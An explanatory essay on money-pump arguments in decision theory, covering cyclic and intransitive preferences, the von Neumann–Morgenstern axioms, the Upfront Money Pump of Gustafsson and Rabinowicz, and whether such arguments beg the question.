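# Money-pump arguments for consistent valuation, and whether they assume their conclusion

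## Preferences, utility functions and the idea of a money pump

Money-pump arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. Such an argument describes a series of trades, each acceptable to someone whose preferences break a rule of consistency, that leaves this person paying for something they could have kept for free. The conclusion is that such preferences are irrational. Decision theorists use these arguments to defend the rules behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Critics object that the arguments persuade only people who already accept the rules.

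The original money-pump example, about a job offer, appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells it with a dean who has three contracts to offer. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. Each time he pays for a contract he prefers to the one he holds, yet he ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the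 trades.

Preferences of this shape are cyclic: the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Where the argument comes from

In the 1955 text, the official is a "cynical department head", the candidate is a Mr. S., the bribes are $25 each, and the story ends as the department head asks for a third. The main argument comes before the bribes. Davidson and colleagues reason that a rational choice picks an alternative to which the chooser prefers no other, and that Mr. S. cannot make one because, whichever job he takes, he prefers another. They then add the department head to make the point obvious. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, also reads the bribes as an illustration, on the grounds that Mr. S. would be just as irrational if nobody took his money.

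Piper and Gustafsson disagree about whether the example needs a sequence of choices. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the department head could offer all three jobs at once, since Mr. S. would then have to take one while preferring another. Piper replies that a single choice reveals only one favourite, so a cycle can exist only across several choices. This reply depends on equating preference with choice. Piper attributes that view to the 1955 paper, but the attribution is doubtful, because Davidson and colleagues thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a lasting disposition, with choices as evidence for it. They would have reconsidered their verdict on Mr. S. had he changed his mind about two of the jobs during the process. On their view, he can have cyclic preferences before he chooses anything. It also means that a money pump has to work on preferences that stay the same throughout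 the trades, because someone who pays to reverse a decision after changing their mind has not been inconsistent.

Using a sure loss as a sign of inconsistency is an older idea. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have a "book" made against them, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Later writers call this a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey made the point only in passing, and philosophers have disagreed since about what he intended to show. Money-pump arguments apply the idea to preferences. Wakker's *History of the Term Dutch Book* lists the 1955 paper as the first to contain one, and Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 publication by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

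Modern money-pump arguments have to meet a stricter standard than the story about the dean. On Gustafsson's definition, a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality must show that agents who violate the requirement but are otherwise rational would, in some possible situation, pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which offers they would face. A candidate who foresaw the dean's third offer could stop before it, and later versions of the pump are designed to prevent this. The payment doesn't have to be money, since someone who doesn't care about having more money isn't irrational to give it away. The agent only has to end up with a souring of what they had, which is a prospect that is certainly worse in one respect they care about and otherwise the same.

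### The rules of consistency

A prospect is anything an agent can choose, whether a sure outcome or a lottery over outcomes. Decision theorists usually start from one relation between prospects, "at least as preferred as", and define the others from it. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. If each is at least as preferred as the other, the agent is indifferent. If neither is at least as preferred as the other, the agent has a preferential gap and does not rank the two, even as equals.

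Indifference and a preference gap can look the same to an observer, since in both cases the agent may take either option. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes them by whether making one option slightly worse leads the agent to prefer the other. A shopper who is indifferent between two identical cartons of milk will take the cheaper one if their prices differ by a cent. Someone who can't say whether they would rather be a lawyer or a musician usually still can't say after the lawyer's salary drops by a dollar.

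Four rules, or axioms, matter for what follows.

Preferences are transitive if, whenever X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, X is also at least as preferred as Z. A customer who would rather have tea than coffee, and coffee than water, should rather have tea than water. Cyclic preferences break this rule, but so do some preferences that contain no cycle, so an argument against cycles does not rule out every violation of transitivity. Gustafsson's example in *Money-Pump Arguments* is a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cares only about taste. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

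Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. A shopper satisfies it for an apple and an orange if she can say which she would rather have, or that she likes them equally. Davidson and colleagues questioned the axiom themselves, asking whether it makes sense to call the Venus de Milo better or worse than *Don Giovanni*. They answered that it holds only within a given set of alternatives, and that one may leave out of the set whatever does not compare. That protects the axiom, but it then offers no guidance to an agent who has to choose between two things that do not compare.

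Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers the Thai restaurant to the Italian one should still book the Thai table after learning that each restaurant has a one-in-ten chance of closing tonight. Many readers will be tempted to break this rule when larger sums are at stake. In a case that *Money-Pump Arguments* describes, an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now she may get nothing either way. The second pair is the first pair with the same one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both options, so her switch in preference violates Independence.

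Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then the agent prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z. Suppose a concert-goer prefers a front seat to a back seat, and a back seat to staying at home. She would give up the back seat for a lottery that almost certainly gives her the front seat and otherwise leaves her at home, but not for one with only a tiny chance of the front seat. Continuity plays a smaller part in the debate over money pumps. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, but he has only something close to one for continuity.

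### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers go with preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a prospect X with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The theorem named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appeared in 1944, connects this formula with the four axioms. If an agent's preferences over prospects with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that, for any X and Y, the agent prefers X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). Conversely, preferences that follow such a function satisfy the axioms. The preferences fix the utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which one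 may choose freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The agent with the millions shows what goes wrong when preferences violate independence. Let getting nothing have utility 0. Her first preference requires that u($1 million) be greater than half of u($3 million). Her second requires that two thirds of u($1 million) be less than a third of u($3 million), which means that u($1 million) must be less than half of u($3 million). No assignment of utilities can meet both requirements.

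The theorem is conditional, so it gives no reason to think that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. It shows that the agent with the millions is not maximising the expectation of any utility function, but not that she is irrational. Concluding that she ought to maximise one requires a separate argument for independence, which money-pump arguments are meant to supply.

### Three things that "non-linear valuation" can mean

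A common suspicion is that money pumps work only on people who value things linearly. "Valuing things linearly" can mean at least three things, which bear on the axioms differently.

The value of a good may not grow in proportion to its amount. A second winter coat adds less than the first, and the same can be true of money. Someone whose utility for money is the square root of the dollar amount gets utility 10 from $100 and 20 from $400. They will be indifferent between $100 for certain and an even chance of $400 or nothing, although the gamble pays $200 on average. This breaks none of the axioms, since the theorem does not fix the shape of the utility function.

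An agent may instead weight a chance of a prize out of proportion to its probability. For example, they may value an even chance of a holiday at much less than half the value of the holiday, regardless of how the holiday ranks among their outcomes. This weighting breaks independence, and it can also produce the pattern with the millions if the agent heavily discounts an even chance relative to a certainty but treats one chance in three as about half as good as two in three.

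Finally, two deals together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. To someone who has no gloves, a left glove or a right glove alone is worth almost nothing, but the pair is valuable. Valuing packages this way violates value additivity, but additivity is not one of the four axioms, so the agent can still maximise expected utility. The utility function assigns a high number to the pair and low numbers to the single gloves. Additivity also fails when extra units of one good decline in value, which makes two deals in that good worth less than their sum.

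Someone who complains that a money pump "assumes linearity" may therefore mean that it assumes independence, that it assumes something about packages that is not in any axiom, or that it restricts the utility function in a way that expected utility theory does not.

### Begging the question

An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that nobody who doubted the conclusion would have reason to accept. To show that an argument does this, a critic has to identify a particular premise and show that a doubter has no reason to accept it. It isn't enough that anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise, because that is true of every valid argument. An argument can beg the question in three ways, some more damaging than others.

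An argument's premise may be its conclusion reworded. Suppose someone argues that rational preferences are complete because a rational agent always has a view on how any two prospects compare. The premise and the conclusion are the same claim, so the argument gives someone who doubts completeness no reason to accept it.

A premise of a money-pump argument may be a special case of its conclusion. In arguing for transitivity, Gustafsson at one point assumes that if an agent is indifferent between X and Y, then the agent prefers X to a soured Y, meaning Y made worse in one respect. This is transitivity restricted to cases where two of the options differ in a single respect, and *Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that it assumes at least part of what is at issue. Someone may be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs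 a dollar, even though they prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. For a person who doubts transitivity because of such cases, the premise is as doubtful as the conclusion. The argument may still persuade someone who accepts transitivity for small sourings but doubts it elsewhere, because it derives the cases they doubt from cases they accept.

The premise may also be neither of these, but still one that only people who already accept the conclusion would grant. Suppose the agent with the millions turns down the gamble because ending up with nothing would be worse if she had passed up a guaranteed million. An argument for independence might start from the premise that the value of a result never depends on what else could have happened. This premise does not mention lotteries or mixing, and it is not an instance of independence, but her reason for violating independence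 is also a reason to reject the premise. This charge is the hardest of the three to prove, because the critic has to show that people who doubt the conclusion have no reason of their own to accept the premise. Comparing the wording of the premise and conclusion is not enough to show this, and neither is pointing out that doubters reject the premise.

Gustafsson tests whether a premise assumes the conclusion by checking whether the cases that led people to doubt the conclusion also count against the premise. The trips to Austin and Boston count against his premise about sourings, but not against the premise he offers in its place, that an agent should prefer a gamble that turns out at least as well as its rival whatever happens and better in some event with positive probability. He concludes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this second premise does not assume the point at issue in an argument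 for transitivity. That inference holds for people who doubt transitivity because of cases like the trips. People who reject transitivity on other grounds may also reject the second premise, so the test has to be repeated with their reasons.

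## How the argument against cyclic preferences works

Suppose the coffee drinker with a sweet tooth also wants to eat less sugar. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less. Call the cups with one, two and three lumps A, B and C. She prefers A to B and B to C, but she still prefers C to A, the only pair she can tell apart, so her preferences are cyclic.

In the standard money pump, as Gustafsson sets it out, she starts with A and an exploiter makes her up to three offers:

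1. C in exchange for A. She prefers C, so she accepts.
2. B in exchange for C. She prefers B, so she accepts.
3. A in exchange for B and one cent. She would pay a cent to have A rather than B, so she accepts.

She ends up with A−, which is the cup with one lump and a cent less in her purse, when she could have kept A for free. The dean's candidate paid at every step, but one payment is enough, because the argument requires only that she pay something for what she already had.

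She chose myopically in accepting these offers, treating each trade as if it were the last. Setting a goal at the start does not help much. She cannot aim for her most preferred cup, because for each cup there is another she prefers. Gustafsson therefore considers a more lenient rule, which excludes an option only if she prefers some available alternative both to it and to everything she ranks below it. The rule excludes A−, because she prefers A both to A− and to B, the only cup she ranks below A−. But it allows B, so she may make two trades to get B. Once she has B, she can no longer get A, and the same rule lets her pay for A−.

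### What a strict preference is worth

She makes the third trade only because she will give up something to have A rather than B. Gustafsson generalizes this into the premise that whenever someone prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, there is a souring of X, written X−, such that X ≻ X− ≻ Y. He calls it Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, but it is distinct from the Continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities. The idea is that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, however slim. Without the premise, a person with cyclic preferences could avoid every pump by preferring never to pay for anything.

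One objection is that a small enough payment may not exist. A person may care only about things that come in indivisible steps, such as whole cents or the smallest noticeable amounts of pleasure. If A is worth less than a cent more to her than B, and a cent is the smallest possible payment, she won't pay. Gustafsson answers with a weaker premise, which requires only that she accept some chance of paying. The exploiter then gets his cent only some of the time, but he still risks nothing.

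That answer fails if her preference for less sugar is purely a tie-breaker and money always comes first. She would then refuse even a one-in-a-million chance of losing a cent in exchange for one lump less. But her loss can be extra sugar instead of money. Let the soured version of A be a cup with one and a half lumps. She cannot taste the difference between this cup and either A or B, so she prefers A to it and it to B. If sugar came only in whole lumps, the soured version could be A with a chance of a second lump, which she would still prefer to getting the second lump for certain. The exploiter earns nothing from this, but she ends up with a worse version of what she could have kept. A defender of cyclic preferences gives up little by granting the premise.

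### An agent who sees the offers coming

To show that cyclic preferences are irrational, the pump has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance, because an exploiter who knows more than his victim can take money even from perfectly rational people. Frederic Schick objected in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986) that someone who foresaw the loss could stop trading.

Backward induction makes this precise, starting from the last offer. At the third offer, she would choose A− over B. At the second offer, accepting B therefore means ending up with A−, while refusing means keeping C. She prefers C to A−, so she would refuse. At the first offer, accepting means ending up with C and refusing means keeping A. She prefers C to A, so she accepts. She makes one trade and ends up with C, the coffee with three lumps, without paying anything.

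Her refusal of the second offer depends on a preference outside the cycle, for C over A−. That preference is natural, since she prefers C to A and A to A−, but inferring it from those two preferences is a small use of transitivity. The foresight objection does not depend on her preferring C to A−. Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that if she preferred A− to C, she would expect to make both later trades, so she would refuse the first and keep A. The same reasoning applies to every pump in which a refusal ends the offers, because she correctly predicts where trading will lead and can always stop at the start. She therefore trades only if she prefers the result to what she already has.

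### Repeated offers and the centipede

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a version that it does not stop. In this version, the exploiter comes back three times whatever the agent does, and if she refuses an offer, he repeats it at the next visit. Her final holding depends only on how many trades she makes: A after none, C after one, B after two and A− after three.

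At the last visit she will trade no matter what she is holding, because he is offering something she prefers and no other offer follows. At the second visit she knows she will trade once more. If she has already traded once, accepting gets her A− and refusing gets her B. If she hasn't traded yet, accepting gets her B and refusing gets her C. She prefers the result of accepting in both cases, so she accepts. At the first visit she therefore expects to make two more trades whatever she does, with accepting leading to A− and refusing leading to B. She prefers A− to B, so she makes all three trades and pays. Rabinowicz proves by induction that the same happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments are never large enough to reverse one of her preferences.

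This version also has a weakness, because backward induction has her predict what she would do even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. After one irrational choice, she may have no reason to trust herself to make the next one well. Gustafsson shows how this doubt can let her avoid the money pump. Suppose she believes that if she accepted the first trade, she would turn down the other two against her own preferences and be left with C. She also believes that if she refused the first trade, she would accept the next two and end up with B. Since she prefers B to C, she refuses the first trade and pays nothing. Her beliefs are consistent, because accepting the first trade would have been irrational and she predicts irrational refusals only after that choice. To rule these beliefs out, one would have to require her to trust her own rationality even after she had chosen irrationally,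 which Gustafsson finds implausible.

Rabinowicz suggested that in a short series, an agent who is firmly convinced of her own rationality could dismiss a lapse as isolated. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), replies that this applies only to agents that confident. A less confident agent may lose faith in her rationality after one mistake, and two in a row look less like an accident. Dougherty also accuses Rabinowicz of wrongly claiming that only the final choice in his pump comes after an irrational move. The passage Dougherty quotes is about the standard pump, where the claim is correct, but Dougherty's main point does not depend on the accusation.

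Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, presents a problem in which this doubt does not arise. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes its structure, which also fits the coffee drinker. She starts with A, a cup with one lump, and can make three trades in order: A for B, B for C, and C for A+. If she refuses a trade, the series ends. A+ is A plus a sum of money small enough that she still prefers C, so she would refuse the last trade. Foreseeing this, she would refuse the second, because she prefers B to C, and then the first, because she prefers A to B. She keeps A when she could have had A and the money.

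This behavior is odd, but nobody has taken anything from her. Gustafsson does not count a missed bonus as a sign of irrationality, since even a person who simply prefers more money to less has to miss one in some infinite series of offers. In 2001 Rabinowicz still thought that a scheme that extracted a payment would have to rely on the disputed kind of self-trust.

### The Upfront Money Pump

The 2020 paper shows that it does not. In the Upfront Money Pump the coffee drinker again starts with A. The exploiter first offers to leave her alone with her cup for one cent. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers C for A. Accepting any offer ends the series, and if she refuses all three she keeps A for free. She reasons from the last offer back to the first:

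| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accepts, because she prefers C to A |
| Second: B for A | B | C, by way of the third offer | Accepts, because she prefers B to C |
| First: one cent to keep A | A− | B, by way of the second offer | Accepts, because she prefers A− to B |

So she pays a cent for a cup that was already hers. The argument uses her three cyclic preferences and her willingness to pay a cent to have A rather than B. It doesn't depend on how she ranks C and A−, so it avoids the standard pump's small use of transitivity.

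The argument also no longer depends on whether the agent would trust herself after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, at points she can reach without having chosen irrationally. If it were rational to refuse both the first and the second offer, she would still be rational at the third and would take C. At the second offer she would foresee this, and since she prefers B to C, refusing it would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So if it is rational to refuse the first offer, she will accept the second and end up with B. She would foresee this too, and since she prefers A− to B, refusing the first offer is irrational.

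Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying is clearly rational for someone who expects to end up with B otherwise, which answers the worry that she goes wrong whatever she does. They also show why no similar proof works for the repeated offers. Accepting the first of those trades leads to further choices, and if accepting were irrational, nothing would guarantee that she made those choices well. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the series.

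The scheme extends to cycles of any length. The exploiter begins by offering to leave her alone for a small payment and then offers her the other members of the cycle one after another. He can also charge far more than a cent if she will always pay one more cent to have A over B, B over C or C over A, however much she has already lost. He first offers to let her keep A for $1,000,000.02, and each later offer is a cent cheaper and one step further down the cycle. By the same reasoning, she accepts the first offer.

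### A pump without backward induction

Dougherty avoids predictions about later choices by using dominance reasoning, which recommends an option when the agent prefers its result whatever else happens. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of each. A vendor will offer her three trades, each regardless of what she does about the others. She can trade a vanilla and a little money for a strawberry, a strawberry for a chocolate, and a chocolate for a vanilla.

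If she will accept the other two trades, accepting the first leaves her with one pint of each flavour and less money, while refusing it leaves her with two vanillas, a chocolate and all her money. If she will refuse the other two, accepting the first leaves her with two strawberries, a chocolate and less money, while refusing it leaves her with one pint of each and all her money. In both cases, by accepting she exchanges a vanilla and some money for a strawberry, which is a trade she likes. The same holds if she will accept only one of the later trades. Parallel reasoning covers the other two offers, so she accepts all three and finishes with the pints she started with and less money.

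The reasoning works only if her preference between two flavours stays the same whatever else is in her freezer. Dougherty admits that he sees no way to extend the argument to a second agent, Smith, whose preferences over single pints are cyclic but become transitive once she holds two or more. The argument also doesn't apply to goods that people can hold only one at a time, such as professorships, since nobody can hold three and swap them separately.

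Dougherty's argument also requires that the agent's choices not influence one another. If accepting the first trade would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare her original pints minus some money with her original pints, and refuse. He thinks this independence follows if her choices leave her preferences unchanged and she always decides on the basis of her preferences alone. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that a choice could damage her later rationality, and she might then perversely turn trades down because she prefers to accept them. If they are right, Dougherty's argument does not avoid the doubt about her future rationality either.

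John Cantwell's pump, which they also discuss, doesn't rely on backward induction either. Whatever its victim does first, she ends up paying for something she could have had for free. But she may not have started with that thing, and she may even prefer it to what she had, so it isn't clear that anyone has exploited her.

### Which premises a defender of cycles can accept

Gustafsson lists six premises for his argument from the Upfront Money Pump, the strongest of these schemes. One premise mentions cycles, but it states only that someone with cyclic preferences could face the series of offers, not that such preferences are irrational. None of the six restates the conclusion or is a special case of it. The argument could still beg the question, but only if people's reasons for holding cyclic preferences were also their reasons for rejecting a premise.

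Rabinowicz, who did much to make the pump work, thinks such reasons exist. In an example he takes from George Schumm, a buyer chooses between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding one red, one blue and one green ball. She can tell two shades of a colour apart only when they differ enough. Between boxes 1 and 2 she sees a difference only in the blue balls, and prefers box 2. Between boxes 2 and 3 she sees a difference only in the green balls, and prefers box 3. Between boxes 3 and 1 she sees a difference only in the red balls, and prefers box 1. Each time she picks the box that is better in one respect and, as far as she can see, no worse in any other. This way of choosing is hard to fault, yet it gives her cyclic preferences.

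The table grades the six premises from her point of view.

| Premise | What it claims | Could she accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unidimensional Continuity of Preference | A strict preference leaves room for some small cost | Yes |
| Backward induction | At points she can reach without irrational choices, she acts on predictions of her own rational choices | Yes, unless she judges each choice by the whole range of outcomes still within reach |
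| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still reach | Yes, unless she thinks that earlier plans bind her |
| Possibility of the pump | Someone with the cycle could face this series of offers | Yes for ordinary goods |
| Principle of Unexploitability | Someone who knows the offers does not pay for what she could have kept by refusing them all | Yes, with a dispute about "could" |
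| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | If preferences force an irrational choice in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation | She has a reason of her own to refuse |

Arif Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017) challenges backward induction. An agent who follows a policy of self-regulation, as Gustafsson describes it, avoids any option that could lead to something she would not choose from everything still available to her. The coffee drinker would never choose A− if she could choose freely between A, A−, B and C. If she self-regulates, she therefore refuses to pay at the first offer, and she needs no earlier plan to do so. Rabinowicz's account of preference gives this some support. On his account, a preference between two things settles which is worth choosing when only those two are on offer, but leaves open what she should choose from a larger set.

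But she expects to end up with B if she refuses, and she prefers A− to B. Gustafsson objects that the proof for the Upfront Money Pump applies equally to self-regulators. Ahmed answers that self-regulators at least avoid exploitation, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether their preferences are rational.

Gustafsson also constructs a pump in which self-regulation does not help. The coffee drinker holds a ticket that will bring her A, B or C with equal chances. After the draw, the exploiter will offer, for two cents, to swap her cup for the one she prefers to it. She knows that she will accept whichever cup she draws, so keeping the ticket means equal chances of the three cups and a loss of two cents. Before the draw, he offers not to propose the swap if she pays him one cent. She accepts, because this gives her the same chances for a cent less. She would not have picked either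 result from the full range of outcomes, so self-regulation gives her no reason to avoid one rather than the other. Someone who rejects backward induction on Ahmed's grounds must still answer this case.

Decision-Tree Separability rules out another way to avoid the pump, which is to plan at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan. Whether the principle already assumes the Independence axiom is a separate dispute, but the buyer's reasons for her preferences do not commit her to following plans. Planning also would not help everyone with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz distinguishes benign cycles, where the agent can still pick a reasonable option from the whole set, from vicious cycles, where she cannot and so has no plan she can justify adopting.

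The offers are clearly possible when they involve coffee, ornaments or job contracts. The doubtful cases come from population ethics. Many people rank a large population of very happy people above an enormous one whose lives are barely worth living. They rank the enormous population above a third, mixed population, because the enormous one contains more well-being overall. The mixed population consists of the very happy people and a vast number of others, whose lives are slightly worse than those in the enormous population but still worth living. The same people rank the mixed population above the very happy people alone, because it only adds lives worth living.

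Gustafsson considers one way to block the pump for this cycle, which is to hold that a person could have come into existence only through the exact history that produced them. The same extra people could not then appear at different points in a series of offers. He rejects this view by comparing it with the claim that each of us could have died only in the way we will in fact die. Few would accept that claim, and he sees no reason to treat the beginning of a life differently from its end. Even if the defense worked, it would protect only cycles about who exists.

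Backward induction requires the coffee drinker to pay the cent, which the Principle of Unexploitability forbids. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability implies that preferences that would put her in this position are irrational even if she never meets an exploiter.

She might object that keeping A was never really open to her, because she knew that she would take B. Gustafsson grants that paying is sensible given her preferences, but he is criticizing the preferences themselves, and he says that she cannot count on herself to keep A only because they are cyclic. She might also say that having a cup she paid a cent to keep is a different outcome from having the same cup and being a cent poorer for some other reason, which raises the question of how finely one may describe outcomes. Neither objection requires her to defend paying for what she could have had for free, so she can still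 accept the Principle of Unexploitability as a rule about choices.

Preferential Invulnerability is harder for the buyer of ornaments to accept. Gustafsson supports it by arguing that there is no rational luck, so whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation they happen to be in. The buyer can agree with this and still deny that her preferences are irrational in any situation. Rabinowicz holds that an attitude should be judged by its grounds as well as its consequences, and that an attitude with good grounds may remain rational even though someone could exploit it. He compares a person who has good evidence that someone will brainwash her tomorrow into doubting something true. She is right to distrust her future opinion, although a bookmaker can use the difference between her present and future opinions to make her lose money. Rabinowicz concedes that the comparison is imperfect,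 since someone with cyclic preferences does not expect her attitudes to get worse. But the buyer's reason for refusing the premise is the same as her reason for having the cycle, namely that each of her preferences is well founded. If she refuses it, she must accept that a person whose preferences are all rational can face a series of offers in which she chooses irrationally whatever she does.

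## Extending the argument to intransitive indifference

The Upfront Money Pump works only on someone with a full cycle of strict preferences. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has no such cycle. Let A, B and C again be the cups with one, two and three lumps. She is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but she prefers C to A, which violates transitivity.

Suppose the exploiter tries the pump on her while she holds C. He offers to leave her alone for a cent, then offers her A, then B. If she still holds C at the last offer, she is indifferent between keeping it and taking B, so she may end up with either. Knowing this, she turns down A at the second offer, because she likes B no less than A and prefers C to A. At the first offer she therefore expects to end up with B or C for free. C minus a cent is no better than either, so she keeps her cent.

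The pump also fails if only two of the three preferences are strict. Suppose another drinker wants less sugar as well as a sweeter taste. She prefers A to B and B to C, but C's sweetness exactly makes up for its extra sugar relative to A, so she is indifferent between A and C. If she starts with A, she need not accept C at the last offer. Gustafsson cites Robert Nozick's 1963 work on why the argument must cover such cases, and remarks that writers often skip this step. His own argument for transitivity assumes completeness, which he defends separately, so it does not cover people who neither prefer one of two cups nor are indifferent between them.

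### Breaking indifference with a small payment

One way to extend the argument is to attach small payments to the options until every indifference becomes a strict preference. Suppose the drinker who cares about taste also prefers to keep her money, and would pay two cents to have C instead of A. The exploiter prices B at one cent and C at two.

1. She prefers A for free to B for one cent, because they taste the same and A is cheaper.
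2. She prefers B for one cent to C for two cents, for the same reason.
3. She prefers C for two cents to A for free, because she can taste the difference and it is worth two cents to her.

She now has cyclic preferences, and the Upfront Money Pump works on her. For the drinker with two strict preferences, a single payment is enough. Gustafsson calls this the souring approach and credits it to a 1990 book by Edward McClennen.

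The first two steps assume that a small payment always breaks an indifference. This drinker would find that assumption hard to reject. She is indifferent only because the cups taste the same to her, so a cent should decide her choice.

The traveller who ranks Austin equal to Boston, whether Boston is free or costs $1, can reject the argument. Her preferences violate transitivity in the same way as the coffee drinker's, but the exploiter can turn them into a cycle only if she prefers Austin to Boston for $1, which she doesn't. Transitivity would imply that preference. She ranks Austin equal to free Boston and prefers free Boston to Boston for $1, so Austin would have to be at least as preferred as Boston for $1. If the reverse also held, Boston for $1 would have to be at least as preferred as free Boston, but she prefers the free trip. This reasoning assumes transitivity, which the argument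 is supposed to establish. Gustafsson's *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences* (2010) makes this objection.

In his 2022 book, he replies that a variant of his pump against preferential gaps would exploit the traveller, since her indifference survives a small charge and so behaves like a gap. The pump requires her to stay indifferent whichever of the two trips carries the charge. She must also be cautious, which means avoiding an option that might leave her worse off and could not leave her better off, even if she feels sure she would later choose well. The traveller therefore isn't safe from exploitation, but the argument depends on this rule of caution instead of the premise about payments.

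### A weaker premise about bonuses

The argument works against the drinker with two strict preferences if we assume only that adding a small bonus to one of two equally ranked options does not make it worse than the other. The traveller can accept this premise, since someone can agree that Boston with a free dollar is no worse than Austin while denying that it is better.

C+ is the cup with three lumps and a bonus so small that the drinker still prefers B to it. She starts with A, and the offers end once she accepts one.

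| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: C for A | C | A | Either, because she is indifferent |
| Third: C+ for A | C+ | A or C | Accepts, because C+ is better than C and no worse than A |
| Second: B for A | B | C+ | Accepts, because she prefers B to C+ |
| First: one cent to keep A | A− | B | Accepts, because she prefers A− to B |

In this pump, the agent pays for a cup she could have kept for free. Assuming completeness, Gustafsson uses the pump to defend the limited rule that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. The third step needs a rule for choosing when a later choice could go either way, but it doesn't need the assumption that a payment always breaks indifference.

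This method does not work on the drinker who cares only about taste. She ranks B equal to both other cups, so a bonus added to B may make it better than both, in which case no cycle results. Ruling out her preferences requires either the stronger premise about payments or a different method.

### Three tickets and a wheel

George Schumm's example of boxes of ornaments suggests a money pump for intransitive indifference. The buyer's preferences among the boxes form a cycle, which comes from three patterns of intransitive indifference, one for each colour of ball. The cycle therefore arises only for someone who has the same pattern in three respects. Gustafsson's 2010 paper replaces the three respects with three chance events, so that one pattern is enough.

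Suppose a wheel stops on red, blue or green, and the coffee drinker can hold one of three tickets:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

On red and on blue, she likes the cup from ticket 1 as much as the cup from ticket 2. On green, ticket 1 gives her C instead of A, and she likes C better. Ticket 2 has the same advantage over ticket 3 on blue, and ticket 3 has it over ticket 1 on red.

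Under Gustafsson's dominance principle, an agent must prefer a gamble that cannot turn out worse than its rival and may turn out better. She must therefore prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2, ticket 2 to ticket 3, and ticket 3 to ticket 1. If she starts with ticket 1, she will pay a cent to keep it.

The same table works for the drinker with two strict preferences and extends to longer chains, such as a hundred cups that each contain a few more grains of sugar than the last, with a hundred tickets and a hundred events. This argument doesn't depend on completeness, as long as the drinker ranks each cup against the next and the last against the first.

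This argument doesn't require a payment to break an indifference, so the traveller can't object that a dollar would leave her indifferent. But it does rely on a strong form of dominance. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that decision theorists universally accept only a weaker principle, which applies when one gamble is better in every event. The tickets are better in only one event and equal in the others. The objections he mentions to the stronger principle come from game theory, where applying it repeatedly can rule out very natural equilibria. He thinks they don't affect this argument, because nobody is playing against the drinker.

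She has a more direct reason to hesitate. If the three colours are equally likely, every ticket gives her one chance in three of each cup. Someone who judges gambles only by the chances they offer, as expected utility theory does, will be indifferent between the tickets and will not pay to keep one. Gustafsson defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, so the three tickets are the same prospect. Nobody can prefer a prospect to itself, so this definition and the dominance principle together rule out the drinker's preferences without any appeal to exploitation.

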